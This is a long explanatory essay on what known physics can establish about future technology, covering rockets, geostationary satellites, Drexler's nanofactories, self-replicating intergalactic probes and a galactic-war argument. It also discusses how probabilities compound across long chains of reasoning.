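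These are the latest possible dates for the end of steady growth. Growth could stop much earlier if ideas run out or a catastrophe wrecks the economy. It could also speed up and reach the limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

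## What can known physics establish about future technology?

Karnofsky's arithmetic shows roughly when steady growth has to stop, but not what people could build before then. One way to find out is to design machines that nobody can make yet and check the designs against laws that physicists have tested.

### Designing machines that nobody can build yet

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his books on nanotechnology, calls this **exploratory engineering**. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that a design of this kind leads to an understanding of what a future factory could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

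The engineer starts by choosing a design that operates only under conditions where the physics has been tested. Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes a strict rule from Drexler's 1992 textbook *Nanosystems*, which rejects any device that needs materials stronger than those "known or described by accepted physical models". In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Szabo excludes wormholes because the physics is too new, and much better long-range weather forecasts because they would need new science as well as new engineering. He argues that later discoveries would not invalidate a design that follows these rules, because the theories behind it have already passed so many tests.

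The engineer then leaves wide margins. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Drexler imagines predictions that may be wrong by 10 percent for reasons nobody understands. A scientist would want to know why, but an engineer can add a 50 percent safety margin and proceed with the design.

The conclusion is only that a device at least this good could work. Drexler describes the aim as finding "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with physically possible devices. Somebody may later find a much better design, or nobody may ever build such a device.

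### Rockets and satellites

The standard success story is that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who worked out in 1903 how a rocket could reach space. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. If it has mass *m* and throws out a small amount of propellant d*m* at speed *v*, conservation of momentum means that it speeds up by *v* d*m*/*m*. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from *m*₀ to *m*₁ gives

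Δ*v* = *v* ln(*m*₀ / *m*₁)

where Δ*v* is the total gain in speed. The mass ratio *m*₀/*m*₁ that a rocket needs is therefore e^(Δ*v*/*v*), which climbs steeply if the exhaust is slow.

Reaching low Earth orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres per second. Orbital speed accounts for 7.8 of that, and the rest makes up for losses to gravity and air resistance during the climb.

| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio needed | Share of launch mass left for tanks, engines and cargo |
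|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | 8.5 | 12% |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 3 | 23 | 4% |
| Gunpowder | 2 | 110 | 0.9% |

A rocket that was 12 percent structure and cargo would be hard to build, but early twentieth-century metals were not obviously too weak for it. Gunpowder would leave less than 1 percent for structure and cargo. In Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler*, Drexler says engineers of that period could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures fairly well, although they had no way of making the vehicles. They were confident that multistage rockets, which drop their empty tanks as they climb, could reach orbit.

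*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, notes that the first rocket reached space 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957, using kerosene where he had preferred hydrogen. The change of fuel did not affect the claim that spaceflight was possible, which needed only one combination to work.

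The gunpowder result in the bottom row of the table is easier to misuse because it does not rule out reaching orbit with other solid fuels. In 1970 Japan launched a satellite on a four-stage rocket that burned only solid propellants, which were much better than gunpowder.

Epoch AI's other example is Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1945 proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through satellites that stay above one spot on the equator. A satellite does this if it takes a day to go round, and the radius of its orbit follows from Newton's law of gravity:

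*r* = (*GMT*² / 4π²)^⅓

For the Earth's mass *M* and a period *T* of one day, the orbital radius *r* is about 42,000 kilometres, which puts a satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the ground. Three satellites at that height can serve nearly the whole planet. Engineers put the first geostationary satellite in place in 1964.

Clarke got much of the rest wrong. He imagined space stations with crews living aboard, and guessed in a letter that such satellites were perhaps half a century away. He also couldn't know that they would fly through a belt of trapped radiation, which physicists discovered in 1958, or that engineers would have to protect the electronics from it. Fewer than half of the long-range predictions in Karnofsky's sample of Clarke's work came true. Clarke was right about the satellites because he was asking whether such a system could work, which is an easier question.

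### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used exploratory engineering on a far larger scale to examine whether one civilisation could launch self-copying probes at every galaxy within reach. If it could, the absence of visible aliens would be more puzzling, because visitors could have come from millions of other galaxies as well as from our own.

The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine rock and launch it into space, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting rock, that half of the rock is usable, and that turning it into working collectors takes five years. Under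 these assumptions, the machines would take apart the whole planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass would make a shell of iron half a millimetre thick around the Sun.

The swarm powers magnetic guns or lasers that launch the probes. Each probe coasts to its galaxy, brakes with a rocket, lands on something like an asteroid and makes copies of itself. The replicator, the part that does the copying, weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure by comparison with living things, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. They took their upper limit of 500 tonnes from a detailed design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

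| Braking rocket | Launch speed | Probe mass | Target galaxies | Launch time | Launch time with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times hold only if the swarm's entire output goes into the project. Armstrong and Sandberg don't expect anyone to do that. They argue that a civilisation spread over a few stars could power the launches with spare energy.

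They consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. The braking rocket follows a version of Tsiolkovsky's equation adjusted for relativity, so a small loss of exhaust speed means a much larger probe. They assume that the fission rocket releases 90 percent of the energy in its fuel. At 50 percent, which they say existing reactor designs could exceed, the equation gives a probe of 3,500 tonnes instead of about 31. The launch would then take about two days instead of half an hour.

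Dust is worse for the fastest probes. At 99 percent of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. To expect one arrival at each galaxy, the civilisation has to launch

*R* = e^(*dAρ*)

probes towards it, where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies *R* is about 31, so Armstrong and Sandberg allow for 40. Ten times as much dust would raise *R* to roughly 700 trillion. They warn that this would make it difficult to get beyond the nearest galaxies, though slower probes would suffer much less. Those need fewer than two launches per galaxy, which would rise to at most about 1,000.

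A rough calculation shows that heat is a problem too. Most of the power that does not lift rock would end up warming Mercury. If the machines released it at the surface over four years, the surface would have to be hotter than 10,000 kelvin to radiate it away, about twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. If Mercury were kept at 1,000 kelvin, the job would take around 100,000 years, unless the machines wasted far less energy or did most of the work elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg mention cooling only as a worry about the planet's core.

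The launchers need more work as well. A gun accelerating a probe to half the speed of light at a million times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 1.4 million kilometres long, more than three times the distance to the Moon. Lasers or particle beams would not need a barrel, but Armstrong and Sandberg do not design any launcher in detail.

The "31 years" and "six hours" are therefore fragile, but the broader conclusion is much more robust because it has a large margin for error. A swarm with a thousandth of the collectors could still complete the launch in 250 days instead of six hours. Even 100,000 years is short compared with the billions of years the probes would spend travelling.

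The replicator matters more than any of these numbers. Nobody has designed a 30-gram machine that can wait a billion years, land on an unknown rock and build a factory, so Armstrong and Sandberg have to assume much more than Tsiolkovsky did. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is a law of physics. The study supports the conditional claim that a civilisation with durable replicators and a small share of a star's power could send the replicators to other galaxies.

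### One design against every design

Known physics can more easily establish that a technology is possible than that a limit will always hold. To show that a technology is possible, it is enough to know the physics of one working design under the conditions in which it will run. A limit has to hold for every machine that anyone could ever build, including machines that use undiscovered laws, because a single exception would make it false.

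For the same reason, one mistake need not ruin a possibility claim. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, repeat an example of Drexler's in which a machine has five essential parts, such as a motor and a vacuum pump. Engineers know ten ways of making each part, and each way has a 50 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one way works for every part is

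(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.995

With only one option for each part it would be 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

The calculation assumes that the options fail independently. If there is a 10 percent chance that a shared problem rules out every pump, the chance of success cannot be higher than 90 percent, however many more pumps the engineers think of. Dust is a shared problem for probes on the same route, because they all fly through it. The radiation belt could have been one for Clarke's satellites if engineers had found no way to protect them.

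Physicists can set limits on machines that nobody has invented. *Physical Limits of Computing* describes how to derive firm upper bounds on what computers can do from fundamental principles, without assuming any particular technology. But the bounds apply to physics "as it is currently understood", so they again depend on the assumption that known physics is complete.

The speed of light is the most important limit in writing about radical futures. In special relativity, an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has energy

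*E* = *mc*² / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

which grows without bound as *v* approaches *c*. In 2000 physicists at CERN accelerated electrons until they had about 200,000 times as much energy as they have at rest. The electrons were still travelling about four millimetres per second slower than light, and no amount of extra energy would have closed the gap. The claim that nobody can push an object past the speed of light in ordinary space is therefore about as secure as a limit claim can be.

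The claim that nobody will ever arrive anywhere before light does is less secure. General relativity allows space to bend and stretch, and in theory a wormhole could join two distant places by a short path. Two problems count against this possibility, though neither proves it impossible. Known designs for a crossable wormhole require negative energy in amounts that nobody knows how to produce. In relativity, faster-than-light messages would also let people send signals into their own past, which most physicists take as a strong hint that something forbids such messages.

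A single contrary experiment could also overturn a claim about a physical limit. In 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy and arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The main cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. Most physicists had expected a mistake of this kind, but they still had to look for it.

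For many forecasts, the remaining doubt matters little. If Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe would work, a civilisation can travel at half the speed of light, and if relativity's speed limit holds, it can't travel faster than light. Together, these bounds would tell a forecaster a mature civilisation's top speed to within a factor of two.

### Are ultimate limits easier to work out than the next century?

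Sandberg and Tegmark think the ultimate limits of technology are easier to analyse than the technology of the next hundred years, because the limits depend only on physical laws and how much matter and energy there is.

The history of engines supports them. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Later physicists, including Thomson, helped turn this into a formula:

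maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*cold / *T*hot

In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. With steam at 600 °C and cooling water at 20 °C, at most 66 percent of the heat can be turned into work. This limit still holds for every power station that runs on heat, although Carnot believed that heat was a fluid. But to describe the engines of 1924, someone in 1824 would also have had to foresee petrol engines, steam turbines and electricity grids.

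But that forecaster could not have used Carnot's limit to predict how good engines would become. Most steam engines of the time turned only a few percent of their heat into work, so the limit was compatible with anything from no progress to a tenfold improvement. It also applies only to heat engines. A fuel cell, which turns chemical energy directly into electricity, can exceed it. Ultimate limits may be easier to calculate than the next century's technology is to predict, but too loose to be useful for forecasting it.

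Wolfram (2009), in *What Is Ultimately Possible in Physics?*, doubts that people could work out all the limits on technology even with a final theory of physics. He builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. If it is still running after a trillion steps, it might stop on the next one or never.

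Wolfram thinks the question of whether wormholes are possible may be similar. Physicists who had the final theory might still have to calculate what happens to one arrangement of matter after another. If some arrangement produced a wormhole, they would know that wormholes are possible. If none did and the universe were infinite, the search would never end. In the worst case, people could confirm that a technology is possible but could never confirm that one is impossible.

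This doubt does not affect every limit. Wolfram accepts that some features of the universe follow simple laws that determine what is possible. Conservation of energy, for example, lets a physicist reject a perpetual-motion machine without studying its gears. Wolfram may also have overestimated how often questions that people care about have no obtainable answer. In the same essay, he guessed that a "substantial fraction" of the famous unsolved problems in mathematics were impossible to solve for this reason, but several of the most famous have since been solved.

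Wolfram adds that what counts as possible depends on what people want. Someone who wants a letter to arrive faster can send the words instead of the paper. If people one day exist as software, they could travel at the speed-of-light limit without a ship, as a signal, provided that a machine at the other end could receive them.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's main example is much more disputed than the rocket. In *Nanosystems* he analysed factories in which tiny machines would build objects by pressing molecules into place. He calculated that each machine could perform more than a million operations per second and that a factory could make a kilogram of product in under three hours. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. At a million operations per second and one atom per operation, a single machine would take 1.6 trillion years to place them all, so the factory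 would need about five million billion machines working together to finish in three hours.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, attacked the idea in 2001. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) recounts his two objections. The first, "fat fingers", was that controlling a reaction would take about ten atoms' worth of tools, which would not fit around the spot where the new atom goes. The second, "sticky fingers", was that the atoms would stick to the tool and not come off.

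Drexler replied that about three atoms would be enough to do the work, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms. In 2003, working at 78 kelvin, a Japanese team used a microscope tip to pick silicon atoms off a surface and put them back. Rintamaki, who supports Drexler, lists five milestones: moving atoms mechanically, building a three-dimensional structure that way, and then building a motor, an assembler and an object large enough to see. By 2024, experimenters had clearly passed only the first.

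Smalley took the harder side of the argument by claiming that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Objections to particular tools cannot establish such a limit. Freitas and Merkle quote this claim alongside his remark a year earlier that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong".

Living cells are full of molecular machines, including some that build proteins one piece at a time. For this reason, the physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler's *Nanosystems*, accepts that people will be able to make machines on the scale of single molecules (*Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Soft Machines). But the machines in cells are soft and work in water, so they are weak evidence for Drexler's stiff, diamond-like machines, which would work in a vacuum.

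Phoenix, who then worked for a group that promoted responsible nanotechnology, thinks scientists should either point to a specific error in Drexler's calculations or say "I don't know". He reminds them that even Lord Kelvin, the Thomson who misjudged the Sun, was wrong about aeroplanes. Phoenix's request is reasonable for anyone who calls the factories impossible. But failing to find an error doesn't show that the factories are possible, because the design could still contain one.

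In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question. It concluded, according to *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), that properties such as error rates and speeds "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgment at last, but its conclusion supports much less confidence in his factories than engineers had in rockets. The laws that govern atoms are well tested, but nobody can solve the equations exactly for a machine with millions of atoms, so the calculations depend on approximations. The funder Open Philanthropy also found little consensus about whether or when anybody could develop the technology.

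### A clear view and a short distance

In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson agrees that physics allows Drexler's factories but objects that Drexler expects them to arrive suddenly and perhaps soon. The physics doesn't imply this, because Drexler's calculations are also compatible with technology improving at today's rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia.

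Hanson guessed that in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, engineers had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to building the factories Drexler envisioned. At a steady pace, the rest would take between 63 and 243 years, which Hanson put loosely at one to three centuries. He also rejected Drexler's view that people with such factories would feel they had enough and have little reason to fight. People who grew richer in the past have generally kept wanting more.

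A sound design can go unbuilt for more than a century because nobody has sufficient reason to pay for it. The inventor Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the late 1840s, but nobody built it in his lifetime. The Science Museum in London completed the machine's calculating section in 1991, using parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made, and it worked.

One reader replied that Hanson's estimate assumes human researchers, and that clever machines could make progress much faster. That may be right, but it is a claim about AI and has to be defended separately from the chemistry.

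Rockets and satellites may also make the method look more reliable than it is. Epoch AI admits that it picked its examples to make a point, and that the failures might look far worse. One likely failure is the interstellar ramjet that the physicist Robert Bussard proposed in 1960, a ship that would collect hydrogen from space and fuse it for thrust. In 1978 another writer calculated that the hydrogen would radiate away far more energy than fusion released.

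It is hard to work out how often exploratory engineers have been right, and so how far to trust them in general, because claims that something is possible have no deadline. A machine that nobody has built after a century may still be possible. But readers can still check a particular design. Anybody who understood momentum in 1903 could verify Tsiolkovsky's equation without knowing how often other inventors had been right. The designer's record matters more when readers can check less of the design, and they can check very little of the design for the 30-gram replicator.

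### Adding AI workers to the design

Some AI researchers expect AI to turn possible technologies into actual ones very quickly. Epoch AI quotes Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI considers it plausible that AI will improve very fast once it automates its own research, but complains that hardly anybody has asked how much work each of these technologies would take.

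Its July 2026 proposal combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI labour. A researcher first defines one technology concretely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, copy itself from local materials and launch the copies onward. The researcher then specifies how capable the AI workers are, how many there are, how fast they think and what robots they control. For example, each might match a human who works remotely while running on a single high-end chip. The researcher then estimates how long they would need, and repeats the estimate with different assumptions.

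Epoch AI knows of only one public study of this kind. In it, Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks.

Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so Epoch AI suggests starting with a billion AIs that are only as good as the best human experts. If they could build Drexler's factories within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. Like Drexler's argument about machines, this gives only a lower bound. If the expert-level AIs would fail, cleverer ones might still succeed, but people would at least know which abilities they were arguing about.

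The proposal addresses Hanson's complaint because it would estimate how long a technology would take to develop as well as whether it is possible. But the result would still be a conditional forecast of roughly how many years a given number of AIs, with given abilities and robots, would need to finish the work. An unconditional forecast would also require estimates of how likely it is that such AIs will exist, that anyone will set them to this task and that governments will let them continue, and physics does not provide those estimates.

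The time estimate would also be less certain than the claim that the technology is possible. An engineer can show that a pump would work without knowing how many prototypes will fail first. Where a physical limit sets the delay, however, the estimate may be fairly firm. A larger workforce would not make a hot planet radiate heat any faster, though cleverer workers might find ways to waste less energy or to shorten the five years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for turning Mercury's rock into collectors.

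## How much does a long chain of arguments establish?

Forecasting whether civilisations in different galaxies will fight requires combining many engineering results with guesses about what both sides will want. Beren Millidge (2025) attempted this and concluded that a war between two equally advanced galaxies would favour the defender fairly strongly. Wiblin presented the argument in 2026 and drew lessons for people alive now. Readers can check many of the steps with a pocket calculator, but the argument has enough steps for small doubts to add up.

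### Three ways to attack a galaxy

Millidge imagines the Milky Way defending itself against Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Both civilisations are technologically mature and use the power of all their stars, and neither is more than about ten times stronger than the other.

The attackers first use lasers, one powered by machinery around each star in Andromeda. All the lasers converge on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius, with a combined power of about 10³⁵ watts. The defenders get no warning, because no signal can arrive before the light does. Planets, stars and anything built around them are easy targets because they move predictably.

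Habitats that change course are much harder to hit when the gunners' information is five million years old. Suppose a habitat changes its velocity by 30 metres per second, about the speed of a car on a motorway, just after the light in the gunners' latest image leaves it. By the time the beam arrives, the habitat could be anywhere within half a light year of where the gunners expected it. If they spread the beam over that whole region, it will be only about as bright as sunlight on Earth. A change of 1 metre per second would not protect the habitat, because the beam would have a smaller region to cover. It would be about 900 times as bright as sunlight on Earth and would heat the habitat to about 1,500 kelvin.

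The defenders in Millidge's scenario therefore extract the hydrogen from their stars and divide it among billions of habitats that move at random, each with enough fuel for billions of years. Attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog". This makes them safer, but they waste some energy and think more slowly, because a very large mind works fastest when its parts are close together.

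The second weapon is a projectile that can steer. At 90 percent of the speed of light, each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, so it needs no explosives. It can survey the Milky Way during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight and then pick a target. But it travels slower than its own image. If the defenders can first see it at a distance *d*, and it moves at speed *v*, their warning is

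(*d* / *c*) × (*c* / *v* − 1)

| Where the defenders first see it | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, 2.5 million light years away | 278,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 light years away | 111 years | 10 years |
| 1 light hour away | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

The defenders can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A laser that boils material off one side will push it off course, and in nearly empty space it will then probably hit nothing. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 metres per second would take about 10²⁰ joules. At 90 percent of light speed, the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defenders would use about a millionth of the energy the attackers used. If the defenders saw it only from a light hour away, they would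 have to push perhaps twenty times as hard, but they would still use far less energy than the attackers.

That comparison covers only the projectiles the defenders find. The attackers would make their projectiles cold and dark, and each would split near the target into many small pieces that dodge. Millidge thinks the search tends to favour the defenders, because a large object moving that fast between galaxies would stand out, but he does not consider this guaranteed.

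The third weapon, an invasion fleet, has to slow down. A ship braking from half the speed of light, with exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, must begin braking with about 243 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. From 90 percent of light speed, it needs about 2.5 million tonnes. The exhaust points towards the defenders and would glow for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could brake against thin gas without fuel, but the drag would also make the ship visible. Any survivors would face the industry of a whole galaxy, and their own reinforcements would be millions of years away.

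The attackers in Millidge's scenario therefore send in small self-copying probes only after a long bombardment, and must wait five million years from their first shot to see what it hit. He concludes that they would use up more resources than they could hope to gain. Wiblin adds that if war takes more than it gains, each galaxy will probably stay with whoever settles it first, so what people do in the next few centuries could have permanent effects.

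### Do the mistakes matter?

Millidge writes that the combined laser would vaporise the Earth in ten microseconds. The energy needed to pull a planet of mass *M* and radius *R* apart against its own gravity is about

*E* = 3*GM*² / 5*R*

For the Earth, this comes to 2.2 × 10³² joules. A beam of 10³⁵ watts delivers that in about two milliseconds, about 200 times longer than he states. Wiblin says "a few microseconds", although he has just said that the energy is about a thousandth of what the beam delivers in a second, which implies about a millisecond. The correction does not affect the conclusion, because two milliseconds is also too short for anyone to do anything useful.

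A larger error concerns the mirrors. Light of wavelength *λ* leaving a mirror of width *D* spreads out, and after a distance *L* the spot has a radius of about

*r* = 1.22 *λL* / *D*

To make a spot 300 kilometres in radius with green light, the attackers would need a mirror nearly 50 million kilometres wide, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggests that thousands of kilometres would be enough. The anonymous critique overcorrects, giving a figure at least 2,000 times too large for visible light. Smaller mirrors would still work as weapons, though. If each were 5,000 kilometres wide, the beam would cover a circle almost six million kilometres across. The Earth would receive only one part in 200,000 of it, but that would be enough to vaporise the planet in about eight minutes.

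Millidge also proposes sheltering important machinery behind black holes. This looks wrong because, as the critique points out, a black hole bends passing light inwards and can concentrate it on whatever lies behind. But the habitats don't need the shelter, so the defenders lose little without it.

The argument can absorb mistakes of this size because its margins are so wide. A wrong premise would do far more damage.

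### Six premises and some objections

The case for peace between galaxies needs at least these premises:

1. No undiscovered physics changes the contest, a condition that Millidge sets himself.
2. Lasers, projectiles and fleets are the weapons that matter. He leaves out hacking, propaganda and kinds of warfare that nobody has invented.
3. The two sides are about equally strong.
4. The defenders spread out before the attack and stay on their guard for millions of years.
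5. They can find incoming projectiles and probes in time.
6. Civilisations seldom start wars that they expect to cost more than they gain.

The first five steps in the argument support the claim that defence is easier than attack. The sixth, which concerns motives, connects that claim to peace. Millidge accepts that an attacker might fight out of hatred.

One EA Forum reader questioned the argument's first premise. If a single probe carrying one end of a wormhole got through, the attackers could send forces through the wormhole and would no longer need a supply line millions of years long. The same reader noted that the defenders might have wormholes too, and that a civilisation with time travel could prevent its rivals from ever arising, which would bring peace for reasons unrelated to defence.

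The reader also asked whether attackers could hide their projectiles or send too many to stop. This seems a serious worry for the projectiles but a smaller one for the lasers. If the attackers owned a hundred galaxies, all as near as Andromeda, their beams would be a hundred times as powerful. The habitats would then have to change velocity by 300 metres per second, instead of 30, to dilute the beams to the strength of sunlight.

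Another reader objected that a galaxy-wide civilisation would surely have better weapons than ships, lasers and bullets, and compared Millidge's argument to early ideas about flight. People had expected aeroplanes to be stable, like boats in the sky, and were surprised that they needed constant, skilled piloting. The objection to the second premise is fair, because Millidge is in effect claiming a limit on every weapon an attacker could ever build. But new inventions did not free aeroplanes from gravity, and an unknown weapon would still have to cross 2.5 million light years no faster than light, unless the first premise also failed.

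Strategists disagree about whether the attacker has the advantage even in Earth orbit, with weapons that already exist. Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, calls the common view that space favours the attacker a misperception, but other strategists defend it. Their dispute doesn't involve delays of millions of years, so it isn't direct evidence against Millidge, but it does suggest that judgments about detection, preparation and surprise are hard to get right.

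### What happens when the steps are multiplied?

Suppose somebody finds each of the six premises 90 percent likely, and the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six are true is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so an argument made entirely of likely premises is only slightly more likely than not to have no false ones. To be 90 percent sure of all six, that person would have to be more than 98 percent sure of each.

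| Confidence in each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 74% |

Long arguments work in mathematics and engineering because people can often make each step far more than 99 percent certain, as in the bottom row. They cannot be that certain of a premise about how alert a civilisation will be for millions of years.

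A single bad step can also ruin the whole calculation, as Karnofsky warns in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), a blog post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. His example is Robin Hanson's argument for cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson gave each of ten conditions a probability of 50 to 80 percent. If the probability of one were really one in 100,000, or if he had overlooked an eleventh that unlikely, his overall probability would be far too high, however carefully he had judged the rest.

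### When the argument itself may be wrong

The 53 percent is the chance that every premise is true, which is different from the chance that defenders have the advantage. They might have it even if the argument fails. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for this. If *X* is the conclusion and *A* means that the argument for it is sound, then

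P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not-*A*) P(not-*A*)

P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the conclusion if the argument is sound. Experts normally give only this probability, because no argument can fully account for its own mistakes.

Suppose Millidge's argument would make a defensive advantage 99 percent certain if it were sound, there is a 50 percent chance that it is sound, and otherwise the question is a coin toss. Then

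P(*X*) = 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

The most uncertain of these inputs is the probability that the conclusion is true even if the argument fails. If it were 20 percent instead of 50, the overall probability of the conclusion would be about 60 percent, and if it were 80 percent, the overall probability would be about 90. Someone who thinks unknown weapons would mostly help attackers should give the conclusion a much lower probability than someone who thinks they would help both sides equally.

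Ord and colleagues developed the formula for disasters that experts consider almost impossible, where it makes the most difference. Suppose experts publish a report estimating a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is badly flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk rises to about one in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of such a flaw.

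Ord and colleagues considered fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. One safety paper, written for an American accelerator, used an argument of around 30 steps to put the yearly risk from an exotic form of matter below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. That error rate per step would be low compared with the rate they found in hospitals, where a miscalculated dose can kill and 1 to 2 percent of doses were wrong.

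They divide errors into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as with the ten microseconds. A model can leave out something that the underlying theory covers. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected how one form of lithium would react. Millidge considers only two galaxies without allies, so he may have made a model error if third parties matter. The theory itself can be inadequate, as it would be if wormholes turned out to be practical.

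A second argument can reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 50 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is only 25 percent, and the same inputs then make a defensive advantage about 87 percent likely. A study of whether an accelerator at CERN could produce dangerous black holes used this approach. Its first argument was that such holes would quickly evaporate. The second was that, if they didn't, they would keep an electric charge, so natural ones would already have been caught in stars and planets. The third was that, if both were wrong, dense stars would not have survived as long as astronomers know they have.

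Arguments about galactic war are harder to combine in this way. For example, the argument that attackers would fear retaliation also assumes known physics and roughly equal sides, so it would fail in many of the same cases.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50 percent chance, for a total of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent, and he went on to win the nomination.

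The AI researcher Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and finds three mistakes in typical cases. First, people forget to estimate each stage's probability as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. A candidate who has unexpectedly passed four stages, for example, is probably stronger than anyone thought. Second, people overlook other routes to the same result. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, and someone who never goes above 90 percent can make any result look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

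The first of these mistakes could easily affect the six premises. Much of the doubt about the first, second and fifth comes from the possibility that mature civilisations may know things we don't. If they know nothing that matters, all three premises are more likely to be true together. With 90 percent confidence in each premise, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from 40 percent, if no two would ever fail together, to 90 percent, if they would all fail in the same cases. Multiplying the six probabilities, which gives 53 percent, is valid only if the premises are independent.

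There are also other routes to peace. Both sides might prefer to trade even if defenders have only a small advantage, or there might be nobody else close enough to fight. But counting routes can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a result seem too likely. Anyone who lists ten independent routes to a result and gives each a 10 percent chance will calculate that the result is 65 percent likely.

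Yudkowsky recommends never using this style of reasoning, but that seems too strong. His main example of the fallacy, apart from Silver, was an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman that cryonics was unlikely to work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was by far the most likely. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. One commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament, had used it all the time.

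Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Estimating these probabilities well is difficult because people have to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened. Someone can at least try this with six premises, but it is probably hopeless with thirty.

### On the one hand, on the other hand

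Karnofsky's alternative is to look at a decision from several perspectives and limit the weight of any that is very uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion. He still values long chains of argument for finding new ideas, and trusts them when people have investigated each step thoroughly. Many discussions of the future are already more like his alternative than like a chain, because they list considerations on each side and judge which side is stronger.

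Uncertainty works differently here. An extra premise can only lower the chance that a whole chain is sound, but an extra consideration can push the balance either way. For example, somebody might score the war like this, with positive numbers favouring the defender (the scores are invented):

| Consideration | Score |
|---|---|
| The attackers' information is five million years old | +4 |
| Deflecting a projectile is cheaper than launching it | +3 |
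| Lasers arrive without warning | −2 |
| The attackers choose when to begin | −2 |
| Total | +3 |

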